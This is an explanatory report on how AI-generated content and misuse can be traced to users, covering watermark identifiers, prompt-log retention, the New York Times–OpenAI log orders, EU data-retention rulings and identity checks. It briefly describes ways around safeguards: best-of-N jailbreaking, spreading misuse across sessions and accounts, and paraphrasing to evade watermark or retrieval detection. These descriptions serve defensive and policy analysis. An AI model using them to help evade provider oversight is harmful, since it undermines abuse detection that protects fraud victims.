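The Code encourages signatories to record the AI system's name, its provider and the time of creation in the file's metadata, and they may add the model's version. It doesn't list a user or an account, and it encourages richer metadata only if the provider leaves out privacy-sensitive information. If personal details are strictly necessary or a user asks to include them, their inclusion must comply with EU data protection law, and the Code recommends putting them in a separate field.

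WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation that works with video, objected that the second draft's measure on signed metadata contained no privacy wording. It argued that general data protection law was not enough, because people disagree about what counts as personal data in such metadata. The final measure has privacy wording, but it leaves unclear whether a unique number for each file would count as privacy-sensitive.

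The Code makes logging and fingerprinting optional. A fingerprint is a compact summary of an output, which the provider stores and later compares with a suspect file. According to the law firm Freshfields, the first draft required these measures "where necessary". Under the final version, a provider that uses them must restrict them to output data, let users control what it stores and for how long, and delete the records once they have served their purpose. The Code also states that the measure creates no general commitment to log or retain prompts.

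These limits cover the records a provider keeps to recognise its own content, but the provider may also hold logs for billing, security or abuse investigations. If both sets of records include exact times, someone with access to both could often work out which account produced a particular output.

### Laws that require a number

California, China and India require an identifier in the hidden mark, but the EU does not. The table compares the requirements.

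| Rules | Content covered | Information in the hidden mark | Identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Text, images, audio, video | That AI made or altered the content; system, provider and time encouraged | None listed |
| California AI Transparency Act | Images, audio, video | Provider, system and version, time and date | Unique identifier |
| China's 2025 labelling measures | Text, images, audio, video, virtual scenes | That the content is synthetic; provider's name or code | Content number |
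| India's 2026 rules on synthetic media | Images, audio, video | Which service's computer resource made or altered the content | Unique identifier, where technically feasible |

California's Act applies to providers with more than a million monthly users. It doesn't specify what the unique identifier must identify, so a number for each file would meet the requirement. Each provider must also offer a free public detector, which may show "system provenance data" but must withhold "personal provenance data". Personal provenance data includes any unique device, system or service information that someone could reasonably associate with a particular user. *Watermarking Should Be Treated as a Monitoring Primitive* (Aremu, Zhang and Lukas, 2026) points out that the Act restricts retaining this data as well as disclosing it.

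The same file number could therefore fall into either of California's categories. If the provider keeps no record of who received the file, the number is hard to associate with anyone. If it does keep that record, there is a good argument that the public detector must hide the number. But this restriction applies only to the detector, so it doesn't prevent a court from ordering the provider to look the number up.

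China's measures, in force since September 2025, more directly connect one category of output, content without a visible label, to its users. The measures require visible labels on many kinds of synthetic content and hidden labels in the file's metadata. If a user asks for a version without the visible label, the provider may supply it after explaining the user's own labelling duties, but must then keep logs, including who received it, for at least six months. The logs cover film editors who want a clean image for a legitimate reason as well as forgers. Because other Chinese rules require such services to verify users' real identities, the logs can lead to a named person.

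India's identifier is meant to identify the service that made the content. The rules also require the service to warn users that it may identify them over unlawful synthetic media and, where the law permits, disclose their identity to the victim. The service would need its own account records to identify them.

### How a content number becomes a personal trace

Suppose a picture's metadata contains the number 7F31. A stranger who finds this number in two files can tell that they probably came from the same original, but not who made them. If the provider has a table linking 7F31 to an account, a time and a network address, it can trace the picture to the account with one lookup.

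Searching the log by this unique number is much more exact than using the provider's other clues. If a service makes 10 million images a day, or about 116 every second, metadata that gives only the time to the nearest second leaves about 116 possible requests, while the number leaves one. Searching by number also avoids the chance matches of a search by watermark.

Whether a number in a file is anonymous therefore depends on records outside the file, which the user can't see, and on how long those records are kept. Once the provider deletes the record linking the number to an account, the picture is no longer traceable. A provider can also link a file to an account without putting a number in it, by storing a fingerprint of each output with the account that requested it.

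Taking a screenshot of a picture removes the number along with the rest of the metadata. Someone could also copy an unsigned number from a harmless picture to an abusive one to cast suspicion on another account. A valid C2PA signature guards against this.

### The precedent of printer tracking dots

For decades, many colour laser printers have hidden a device identifier on each page in a faint pattern of yellow dots, too small to notice without magnification or blue light. In 2005 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, decoded the pattern used by one line of Xerox printers. A grid of 15 by 8 dots, repeated across the page, encoded the printer's serial number and the date and time of printing.

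Printer codes were meant to catch counterfeiters, and in 2004 the press reported that Dutch police were using them to pursue people suspected of forging railway tickets. But the printers marked every page, including letters and leaflets. To link a serial number to a person, investigators needed sales records or an organisation's record of who had used the machine.

The best-known case shows how much those other records matter. In 2017 the news site The Intercept published a secret report from the US National Security Agency, and outside researchers read a serial number and a printing time from yellow dots in the published copy. The FBI's affidavit against Reality Winner, the contractor who leaked the report, describes creases suggesting that someone had printed it and carried it out, and an internal audit showing that six people had printed it, but doesn't mention the dots. Winner was one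 of the six, and she had been in email contact with the news outlet from her work computer.

The case is therefore poor evidence that the dots catch people, although commentators often cite it as such. Public records contain little about how often police have used the dots. The dots do show that manufacturers can put an identifier into almost everything a device produces without most owners knowing, and that a code meant to catch banknote forgers can be read just as easily on a leaked document.

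### Following one account across many texts

Aremu and colleagues argue that repeated use of a watermark detector can amount to surveillance. Their main concern is an "internal observer", anyone who can run the detectors and knows which key belongs to which account. This might be a police force that was given access for one investigation. If the police still have access afterwards and the keys haven't changed, they could attribute any later text they find from those accounts without asking the provider again.

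One objection is that providers already log every request. Aremu and colleagues reply that logs stay with the provider, while a watermark stays in the text and can be checked by anyone who has the detector. The distinction is sound. A provider that has to be asked about each text can refuse, but it loses that control once it shares the detection keys.

Their experiments show that a watermark can trace an output to an account without containing an identifier. They tested twelve methods that mark content only as present or absent, and gave each of 16 simulated accounts its own key. By checking which key fitted best, they attributed at least 96% of outputs to the right account with every method. But they tested only 16 accounts, and the 1% false-positive rate applied to each key separately, so the result is weak evidence of accuracy across millions of customers.

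In another test, an outsider with no keys or detector trained a classifier on outputs from 16 known accounts. With 100 examples from each account, the classifier identified the right account for 11.3% of new texts, compared with 6.25% for guessing. With 4,000 examples from each, it was right for 73.0%. Accuracy reached 91.0% in a similar test on images, but the image accounts differed in the shape and size of the hidden pattern as well as in the key, which probably made the task easier.

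Few people publish thousands of AI outputs under their own name, and Aremu and colleagues acknowledge they haven't shown that such collections exist for typical users. Errors would also matter more in real use. When the researchers trained a classifier to pick out one account, it found all 100 of that account's texts but wrongly flagged 3.2% of the other texts. Among 10,000 anonymous texts, ten of them by the target, that error rate would produce about 320 false accusations.

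The most important result for the watermarks now in use is that identification fell to near chance in a control experiment where all the accounts shared one key. With a shared key, every customer's texts carry the same mark, so checking even a thousand texts from one person doesn't help identify that person. The surveillance argument is therefore strong against user-specific keys, but it doesn't apply to Anthropic's watermark as the company describes it.

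A shared mark can still give a clue about which group a user belongs to. OpenAI marks ChatGPT text by default only in the EU, so a detected mark suggests that the text came from a user there or through a developer who had switched the feature on. Anthropic marks text worldwide, so its mark doesn't give this clue.

Text can also reveal its author without a watermark, so sharing one key among users does not prevent this kind of identification. SFist (2026) reports that a Claude model named the journalist Kelsey Piper as the author of 125 words from an unpublished column, and did so again when a friend repeated the test on another computer. Piper has published a lot, so the model probably had much more of her writing to learn from than it has for most people.

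Users also have no easy way to confirm that a provider uses a shared key. A researcher could open several accounts, give each the same prompts and train a classifier to tell their outputs apart. Success would be evidence of separate keys, but failure would prove little, because the classifier might miss them. Aremu and colleagues suspect that watermarks are harder for outsiders to learn when they preserve the model's word probabilities. They want providers to disclose how keys relate to accounts, how long each assignment lasts and who can use the detectors.

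## Logs of prompts and outputs

If all of a company's customers share one watermark, an investigator can use it to identify the company, but the company needs its own log to find the account. The company can also use the log to trace text that never carried a watermark.

### What the provider records for one request

If a customer asked a chatbot to write an email that looks like a bank's security warning, the provider's record would typically contain the prompt, the answer, the time, the account and the IP address. OpenAI keeps logs to catch abuse of its API, the interface through which developers build its models into their own software. These logs may contain prompts, responses and the results of automated classifiers that score text for signs of misuse. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, which covers its consumer chatbot, lists more data, including uploaded files, the model's thinking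 steps, device and browser identifiers, approximate location and subscription details.

The prompt can also show what the user wanted the output for. A fraudster might request the fake warning, but so might a company training its staff to recognise fraud, and the rest of the conversation may show which of them made the request.

If the request came through another company's app, the account in the log belongs to that company. Only the app's own records can show which of its users typed the prompt.

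Zero data retention removes the prompts and answers but leaves other records. Anthropic still keeps classifier results for customers with this arrangement, and OpenAI still keeps administrative logs of events such as changes to API keys. An investigator might therefore learn that an account had triggered a warning but not be able to read what its user had asked. OpenAI makes an exception for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which it keeps for manual review, according to its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026).

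### Searching for an exact copy

A provider that has stored a fingerprint of every output can easily find an unaltered file. But the simplest fingerprint, a hash, changes if a single pixel or letter does, so for text it is usually better to search for a distinctive phrase. An invented reference number in a scam email may appear in only one stored answer, while "I hope this email finds you well" would appear in many.

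A match shows that the words passed through an account, but not that its user was responsible for them. Someone who receives the fake bank warning might paste it into the same chatbot and ask whether it is genuine. If the search covers prompts, or if the chatbot quotes the email in its answer, both the intended victim's account and the fraudster's will match. The provider has to compare the times and read the surrounding conversations to tell the two accounts apart.

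### Searching for an edited text

*Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (Krishna, Song and colleagues, 2023) proposed a search that can find a text after someone has reworded it. The provider stores every output and measures how similar the suspect text is to each one. If the highest similarity score exceeds a threshold, the provider treats the text as its model's output.

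They tested two ways to measure similarity. In one, a neural network turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The similarity between the suspect text's vector y′ and a stored vector yᵢ is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (y′ · yᵢ) / (|y′| |yᵢ|)

Identical texts score 1. The other method uses BM25, a standard search-engine formula that scores texts by the words they share and gives rare words more weight. BM25 performed better, probably because people who reword a text tend to keep its names and technical terms.

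To test the search, the researchers built a model that paraphrases whole paragraphs and used it on 300-token answers to questions. The heaviest paraphrasing reduced watermark detection from 100% to 55.8% for GPT2-XL. BM25 still detected 97.8% of the same paraphrases by searching a store of 3,000 answers. Both methods used thresholds that wrongly flagged 1% of human-written texts.

The search also worked with 15 million stored texts, finding 97.3% of paraphrased passages in the style of Project Gutenberg books but only 80.4% of those in the style of Wikipedia. It found fewer than a quarter of paraphrases cut to 20 tokens, and its performance began to level off at about 50 tokens. It therefore needs less text than most of the user-specific watermarks described earlier, though many scam messages are even shorter.

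*Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, reports that five rounds of paraphrasing can reduce the detection accuracy of a search of the logs by 75%. The survey does not establish whether the texts kept their meaning after five rounds. If they didn't, the paraphrasing also lost the message the attacker wanted to send.

These experiments measured detection rather than attribution, because a search succeeded if any stored output was similar enough, even one from the wrong account. When thousands of pupils ask a chatbot the same homework question, many receive similar answers, and the closest match to a reworded essay may belong to a different pupil. A 1% false alarm rate is also far too high for naming people. Krishna and colleagues acknowledge that the error rate is hard to calculate from the threshold, unlike with watermarks. Each provider would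 have to measure it on its own data.

Searching the log can also misattribute famous texts. If a user asks a model to recite the Gettysburg Address, the search would attribute Lincoln's speech to that user. Krishna and colleagues suggest checking the model's training data too, to recognise such cases.

The search can only find what the provider has stored. The provider can't know which of today's answers will be used in a fraud next month, so it has to keep everyone's. Storing only the vectors would avoid keeping readable text, but it would rule out BM25, which matches words. Storage space is a minor obstacle. Krishna and colleagues estimated in 2023 that a month of ChatGPT's answers would take up about 5 terabytes, roughly the capacity of a portable hard disk.

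Opening the search to outsiders would also let them test guesses about a customer's private text. Krishna and colleagues suggest limiting access to trusted users and answering only yes or no. These limits protect customers when a teacher checks an essay, but police investigating a case would also need to identify the account.

### Linking several accounts

A fraudster can open a new account after a provider closes the old one, and a careful one may spread the work over several accounts from the start. The provider can look for signs that accounts are linked, such as shared payment, device and network details, nearly identical prompts, or one account going quiet just as another becomes active.

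A single shared signal is weak evidence in a large service. If a provider has 100 million accounts, and a signal from a fraudster's account also appears in one in 10,000 unrelated accounts, about 10,000 unrelated accounts would share it. If a second signal were equally rare and independent of the first, only about one unrelated account would share both.

The signals that link accounts are often related. Employees of one firm may share a network, a type of laptop, a company card and a prompt template, so an ordinary office can look like one person with many accounts. A provider that closed every linked account could cut off the whole office because of one employee's misuse.

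Misuse can also be traced to an account whose owner is innocent. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some attempted misuse involved credentials stolen from business customers. The sign of such a theft is a change in how the account is used, such as an unfamiliar network or a new kind of request. The provider needs a record of the account's normal use to notice the change.

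### How long providers keep the records

Retention periods depend on the product, the type of account and whether an automated system has flagged the conversation. The table summarises the policies in OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and the Gemini notice for consumers. The policies for business and API customers come from OpenAI's API terms and plan descriptions, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* and Google's *Additional usage policies*.

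| Record | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved consumer chat | Until the user deletes it | Until the user deletes it | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit |
| Deleted consumer chat | Up to 30 more days | Up to 30 more days | Copies that human reviewers have seen: up to 3 years |
| Flagged content | Longer if needed for security; no fixed period | Up to 2 years; safety scores up to 7 years | Longer if needed for security; no fixed period |
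| API prompts and outputs, by default | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | 55 days |
| Saved business chat | Until the user deletes it, or a limit set by the customer | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | Separate terms for work accounts |

Deleting a chat or using a temporary one therefore doesn't immediately prevent a trace. OpenAI may keep temporary chats for up to 30 days, and Google keeps them for 72 hours. The copies Google keeps for three years may be less useful for tracing than they seem, because Google disconnects chats from the account before sending them to outside reviewers.

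Flagging makes the largest difference to how long Anthropic keeps a record. If a classifier flags a conversation by mistake, Anthropic can keep the record for two years instead of deleting it within 30 days, and can keep the classifier's score for five years after that. The policy applies to both consumers and businesses.

Large businesses have often been able to negotiate better privacy than consumers. OpenAI lets the owners of Enterprise workspaces set a retention period of at least 90 days. A 2025 version of Google's cloud policy exempted customers with invoiced billing accounts from prompt logging for abuse monitoring and let other customers apply for an exemption.

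### Why Anthropic began keeping more

Until June 2026, approved business customers could use any Claude model through the API without Anthropic storing their prompts and outputs. On June 9, Anthropic introduced 30-day retention for its most capable models, beginning with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The rule also covers access through other companies' clouds. The change did not affect consumers, whose chats Anthropic already stored. Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* explains that these models reject requests from customers who have retention switched off, unless Anthropic has expressly authorised an exception.

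Anthropic says it keeps these logs because serious misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts, so that each exchange looks harmless alone. An engineer could ask for an explanation of a company's login system, and later for a program that copies files. But if a third request is for a ransom note, the three together suggest extortion. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* also gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one will get past the safeguards.

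By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in controlled circumstances, such as after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged the content or the law requires it to keep the data.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would continue to offer zero data retention on its frontier models, though it conceded that some risks become visible only across several interactions. Anthropic later restored zero data retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 for eligible customers. Both companies are now developing systems that analyse related requests while the customer holds the stored data.

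### What 0, 7 or 30 days would miss

Without retaining any text, a provider can still run a classifier on each request as it arrives and keep only the score. If one account sends 300 variations of a suspicious prompt, the pattern of scores may stand out. This weakens Anthropic's best-of-N example. But scores are little help if the classifier finds each request harmless, and the provider can't reread the earlier requests once the ransom note arrives.

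Keeping logs for seven days would cover most best-of-N attacks, since software can send hundreds of prompts in a few hours, but it would miss slower campaigns. Suppose a detector needs four related requests to recognise a pattern, and an attacker sends one every five days. A seven-day store never holds more than two of them, while a 30-day store soon holds at least six. The attacker could still evade the 30-day store by sending one request every 12 days, because it would then never hold more than three, but the attack would take more than twice as long.

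Harm can take much longer than 30 days to surface. If a fraud victim complains 40 days after the relevant exchange, Anthropic will have deleted it unless it was already flagged. Anthropic keeps flagged material much longer, so the 30-day limit mainly restricts the time it has to notice misuse rather than the time it has to investigate.

Keeping logs for 30 days instead of 7 also more than quadruples the amount of innocent customers' material in storage at any moment, and so the amount a breach could expose. Anthropic makes a good case for keeping some history, but its case for 30 days is much weaker because it gives no figures on how much misuse was discovered only after the first week.

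### The New York Times case

A copyright lawsuit shows how records kept for one purpose can be used for another. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 for using its articles to build their AI systems, and other news organisations and authors brought similar claims. The newspaper's lawyers allege that ChatGPT reproduces articles word for word, so they wanted to see its answers, including those in chats that users had deleted.

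On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". VentureBeat (2025) reports that OpenAI complied immediately but did not tell users until June 5. For more than three weeks, people could delete a chat or open a temporary one without knowing that OpenAI would keep it indefinitely.

The order covered ChatGPT's free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and ordinary API customers. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) explains that the order did not affect the Enterprise and Edu plans, or API customers with zero data retention. OpenAI had no prompts or outputs from those API customers to preserve.

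OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, but District Judge Sidney Stein kept the order in force in June, according to Law360's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20M User Logs, Judge Orders* (2025). OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on September 26, 2025. It continued to store a limited set of data from April to September 2025, which only a small legal and security team could access. It no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK.

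In a separate dispute over which logs they could examine, the plaintiffs first asked for a sample of 120 million. National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that OpenAI offered 20 million, with identifying details removed, and the plaintiffs accepted. In October 2025, OpenAI instead offered to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. In November, Judge Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million, and Judge Stein upheld her decision on January 5, 2026.

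The judges considered even unrelated conversations relevant, because they could bear on OpenAI's defence that its use of the articles was fair. They also found that the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a court order restricting use of the material sufficiently protected users. OpenAI had cited an earlier case about secretly recorded phone calls, but Judge Stein found that case different because ChatGPT's users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily.

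The 20 million conversations are separate from the deleted chats. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that OpenAI drew the sample at random from conversations dated December 2022 to November 2024, before the preservation order existed. OpenAI already held tens of billions of logs in the ordinary course of business. Ordinary chat histories were enough to give opposing lawyers access to the conversations of people who had no part in the lawsuit.

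Removing names and account details prevents the plaintiffs from looking up a user directly, but the content of a conversation can still identify someone, for example if it mentions an unusual illness and a small employer. If the process missed such clues in one conversation in 10,000, the sample would still contain 2,000 identifiable conversations.

In March 2026 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two further sets of 78 million and 10 million logs, again after removing identifying details, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a website that follows AI copyright cases. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) adds that these logs predate a filter that OpenAI introduced to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text.

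In July the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly destroying evidence. They accused the company of deleting ChatGPT logs and concealing for two years that it had tools to search ChatGPT's outputs for their articles, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. If OpenAI did have such tools, they matter for tracing misuse too, because a tool that can find a newspaper paragraph among billions of answers could also find a scam message. Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026) reports that in early November the parties were still awaiting a ruling on summary judgment, which can decide a case without a trial.

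### European rulings on keeping everyone's data

European judges have spent more than a decade on the related question of whether governments may make communications companies keep records about everyone in case the police need them. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down a directive that made telephone and internet companies store traffic and location data for six months to two years. Such data show who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they wrote or said. The court accepted that the records could help fight serious crime, but objected that the directive covered practically everyone, including people with no link to any crime, and did too little to limit access.

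The court applied similar reasoning to national laws in *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), then set out exceptions in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020). Governments may order general retention for a limited time when they face a serious and genuine threat to national security. To fight serious crime, they may require companies to keep IP addresses or to preserve data about particular suspects. The same judgment rejected general retention duties for hosting services, so the principle extends beyond telephone companies.

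Short retention periods do not remove the risk to privacy. A German law required companies to keep location data for four weeks and other traffic data for ten weeks. In *SpaceNet* (2022), the court found the law incompatible with EU law, because even a few weeks of such data can reveal a great deal about someone's private life.

A second *La Quadrature du Net* judgment, in 2024, was more permissive. It concerned a French authority that obtained the names behind IP addresses used to share pirated works. The court allowed general retention of IP addresses, even to fight ordinary offences, as long as companies store them strictly apart from other data so that nobody can combine them into a detailed picture of a person's life. If linking a name to the shared files could reveal such details, a court or another independent body must approve the link first.

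None of these cases involved an AI chatbot, and they limit only what governments can require companies to keep. Logs that a company chooses to keep fall under EU data protection law, which requires a legal basis and allows the logs to be stored only for as long as they are needed for their purpose. Google, for example, relies on its "legitimate interests" in detecting fraud and abuse.

A law that made AI companies keep everyone's prompts for the police would be harder to defend than the directive the court struck down in 2014. The court found that the directive left the core of the right to privacy intact, partly because it didn't reveal the content of communications. Prompt logs are almost entirely content. After *SpaceNet*, limiting retention to 30 days would probably not save such a law.

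A duty to keep only account names and IP addresses, stored separately, would have a better chance. These records could help police find the person behind a known account, but not identify which account had generated a particular text or image. A table linking content numbers to accounts could do that without storing any conversations. However, it would still record every time each customer used the service, and the court has yet to decide how much protection such a record deserves.

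## Identity checks for AI users

An AI provider can use its logs to find which account sent a prompt, but the trace may end there if the account's owner signed up under a false name. OpenAI began asking some customers for government identification in April 2025, and Anthropic followed a year later, though neither company checks everyone.

### What happens to the passport and the selfie

Under the procedure in Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the user photographs an original passport, driving licence or national identity card with a phone, and may also have to take a live selfie. Anthropic refuses photocopies, screenshots and digital IDs. It has hired Persona Identities, a San Francisco company, to do the checking. Companies of this kind generally work in four steps:

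1. Software reads the name, birth date and document number from the photograph and looks for signs of tampering, such as a wrong typeface or the edge of a screen.
2. It tests whether the details on the document agree with one another.
3. It converts the portrait on the document and the selfie into face templates, which are lists of numbers describing each face, and measures how similar they are.
4. It looks for signs that the selfie shows a live person and not a printed photograph, a mask or a generated video.

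The second step catches only careless forgers. For example, passports print a check digit after the holder's birth date. Software calculates it by multiplying the six digits of the date by 7, 3, 1, 7, 3 and 1, adding the results and keeping the last digit of the sum. For 14 March 1985, written as 850314, the sum is 56 + 15 + 0 + 21 + 3 + 4 = 99, so the check digit is 9. The formula is public, so a competent forger will get it right. Most modern passports also contain a chip with a digitally signed copy of the portrait, which a forger can't reproduce without the issuing country's key. But the only equipment Anthropic lists is a phone with a camera, which suggests that its check doesn't read the chip.

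In the third step, software set to require a very close match will reject some people whose passport photograph is nine years old, but with a looser setting someone can use a sibling's passport.

Persona holds the document images and selfies, and Anthropic does not copy them to its own systems. Anthropic's staff can view the records through Persona's platform, for instance to review an appeal. According to ConductAtlas, a service that compares versions of privacy policies, the data Anthropic may collect under the policy that took effect on July 8, 2026 includes the document image and the details on it, the user's photo or video, the face template and the result of the check.

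Anthropic decides how long Persona keeps this data, but its help page gives no period. The Miami Herald, citing TechCrunch, reports that a spokesperson did not say when the information is deleted. Roblox, a games company that also uses Persona, says it deletes users' images immediately after processing. An earlier version of Anthropic's help page stated that Persona had to delete the data in line with Anthropic's retention limits, but the current version omits that sentence.

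OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* does not name the company that runs the checks or give a retention period. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *We need to talk about org verification*, identifies the company as Persona and quotes its privacy terms. Under those terms, Persona destroys face-scan data either once the check is complete or within three years of the person's last contact with Persona, depending on the client's instructions. The quoted passage sets no limit for the document images. TechStory reports that OpenAI's public policies give one year as the usual maximum for biometric data, while researchers who read exposed Persona source code found a maximum of three years. Both figures could be right, since a client may choose a shorter period than the software allows.

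Police may be able to get the identity records too. Anthropic promises on its help page to share them with outsiders only in response to valid legal process. The July policy is looser for personal data in general, allowing Anthropic to disclose it to law enforcement if the company believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary, for example to prevent serious harm or deal with illegal activity.

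### Which users have to show identification

OpenAI's check was originally for organisations that use its API. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025), passing it unlocked advanced models and extra capabilities. IT Brew's *OpenAI’s API verification for orgs a ‘first step,’ say analysts* reports that OpenAI said it introduced the check because "a small minority of developers" deliberately broke its usage policies. Each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. Developers on the forum complained that they had to pass the check to use o3 and, later, some GPT-5 models.

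OpenAI has since widened the requirement and may now ask for a business check, an identity check or both before a customer can use certain products, features, models or programs. Advertisers currently need only the business check. An individual can verify only one account or organisation and doesn't get a new chance after 90 days. People who fail keep the access they already had, but OpenAI's staff can't override the result.

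Anthropic has described the scope of its identity checks in two ways that don't quite match. Its help page lists access to certain capabilities, routine "platform integrity checks", and other safety and compliance measures. In June 2026, a spokesperson gave a narrower explanation of the new privacy policy, saying that the check is for a small subset of users whose accounts Anthropic has flagged but not banned, and lets them appeal (SC Media, *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users*, 2026). Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* limits the July changes to the Free, Pro and Max consumer plans, but business customers can still face checks under other programmes.

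Someone who has never been flagged and doesn't want special capabilities can therefore probably use Claude without showing a passport. But Anthropic has not published what triggers a flag, so users can't be sure they will avoid the check.

Checking only flagged accounts exposes far fewer identity documents than checking everyone, but it is of limited use for tracing. A fraudster who is asked for identification can abandon the account and open another, while a lawful customer with months of saved work has a strong reason to comply. As a result, the company may collect passports mostly from people it flagged by mistake.

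### Stronger proof for stronger capabilities

Companies can also vary identity checks according to what a user wants to do. The clearest examples are in cybersecurity, where the same skill can find flaws for owners to repair or criminals to exploit. Anthropic gave only about 40 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview when it introduced the model in April 2026. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's plan to admit many more defenders and require more verification for more powerful tools.

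Anthropic has since moved towards the same approach. Its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), revised on October 6, replaced a single level of access with three. OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, has two.

| Level | Who may apply | Proof required | Work it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Photo ID and, if asked, a selfie; business details for organisations; a description of the work | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws |
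| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | As above, plus evidence of professional testing work, background checks and stricter account security | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack code |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations | As above, plus authority to test critical systems and a review in collaboration with the US government | Tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
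| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | For individuals, ID, a paid plan and a hardware security key; for organisations, a separate review | Defensive work, with fewer refusals on some models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Separate approval | Advanced authorised tests, with access to specialised models |

The higher levels rely more on evidence that is hard to invent quickly than on a passport. A small testing firm applying for Red Team Access can qualify with a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a recent report, work order or client reference. A criminal could set up such a firm, but would have to register it at least a year before applying.

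Both companies also try to ensure that the verified customer is still the one using the account. An analyst at the research firm Gartner told IT Brew that criminals can get around user verification by hijacking a logged-in machine or its credentials. OpenAI now requires individual Daybreak users to register a physical security key, which thieves can't copy as they can a password. Anthropic requires organisations with Defense Access to replace API keys at least every seven days, and will stop allowing long-lived keys at that level on December 15.

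Anthropic's programme requires verified users to let the company retain their data so that it can watch for misuse. Only organisations that already have a retention exemption for Fable or Mythos models can use the programme with zero data retention, and only internally. OpenAI treats verification and data retention separately, and Daybreak approval does not include zero data retention by default.

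Anthropic holds both a verified name and a record of the prompts for most members of its programme. This makes tracing misuse much easier, but the harm could be unusually serious if the records were stolen, because a researcher's prompts might describe an unrepaired flaw in a hospital's network.

The verified name may still not belong to the person who misused the AI. An organisation verifies the person who applies, then adds colleagues, up to 75 for Red Team Access. On a Team plan, Defense Access covers every user.

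OpenAI removed some individuals' Daybreak Blue access after correcting a technical fault in its verification process. It apologised and told them to reapply, but did not guarantee approval.

Checking every user's identity would close some of the gaps in tiered access, which doesn't prevent many common kinds of misuse. Romance scams and fake bank warnings, for example, don't require a specialised cyber model. But users would lose far more privacy. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* puts Anthropic's user base in the tens of millions. If Anthropic had 30 million users and a universal check wrongly rejected 2% of them, it would shut out 600,000 people, and Persona or a similar company would hold copies of millions of identity documents. The check would also tie every private conversation to a legal name, as South Korea's former real-name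 law did for comments on large websites.

Tiered checks are therefore much easier to justify than universal ones. People who fail a tiered check lose access only to the specialised capability, and security professionals often have to prove who they are to their clients anyway.

### Moving the check to cloud companies

Someone who rents computers from a cloud company can run an open-weight model on them without passing any AI developer's identity check. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government require cloud companies to verify their customers.

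Egan and Heim were mainly concerned with the training of very powerful models, rather than everyday misuse. The government would set a threshold for computing power and adjust it over time, so that only customers buying enormous amounts would face the check. Providers would keep records and report high-risk customers. Egan and Heim also note that a provider can cut off a rented service at any time, whereas a government that regulates only the sale of chips has little control once a buyer has them.

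In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would generally require US cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when their services were used to train large AI models (Arnold & Porter, *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification*, 2024). Mayer Brown (2024) compares the identity check with the programmes that banks have run for many years. Unlike Egan and Heim's scheme, the check had no high computing threshold, so it could have covered a foreign student renting one small server. Cloud companies would also have to ask their American customers enough to establish that they weren't foreign.

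That rule has not taken effect. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists it as proposed but not enacted. The proposal was based on two executive orders. President Trump revoked the one on AI in January 2025, but the other, from 2021, had already called for customer checks to combat foreign cyberattacks.

A different rule took effect on November 19, 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. They also need one if only the customer's ultimate parent company is based there. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access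 to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), US export controls previously did not stop data centres from renting such chips to customers who couldn't legally import them.

The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. That equals roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, far more than a scammer would need. The rule gives data centres a reason to find out who owns their largest customers, but not to identify the individuals using the chips. None of these measures would do much to trace someone who rents a single chip for an afternoon to make abusive images.

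### What banks have achieved with KYC

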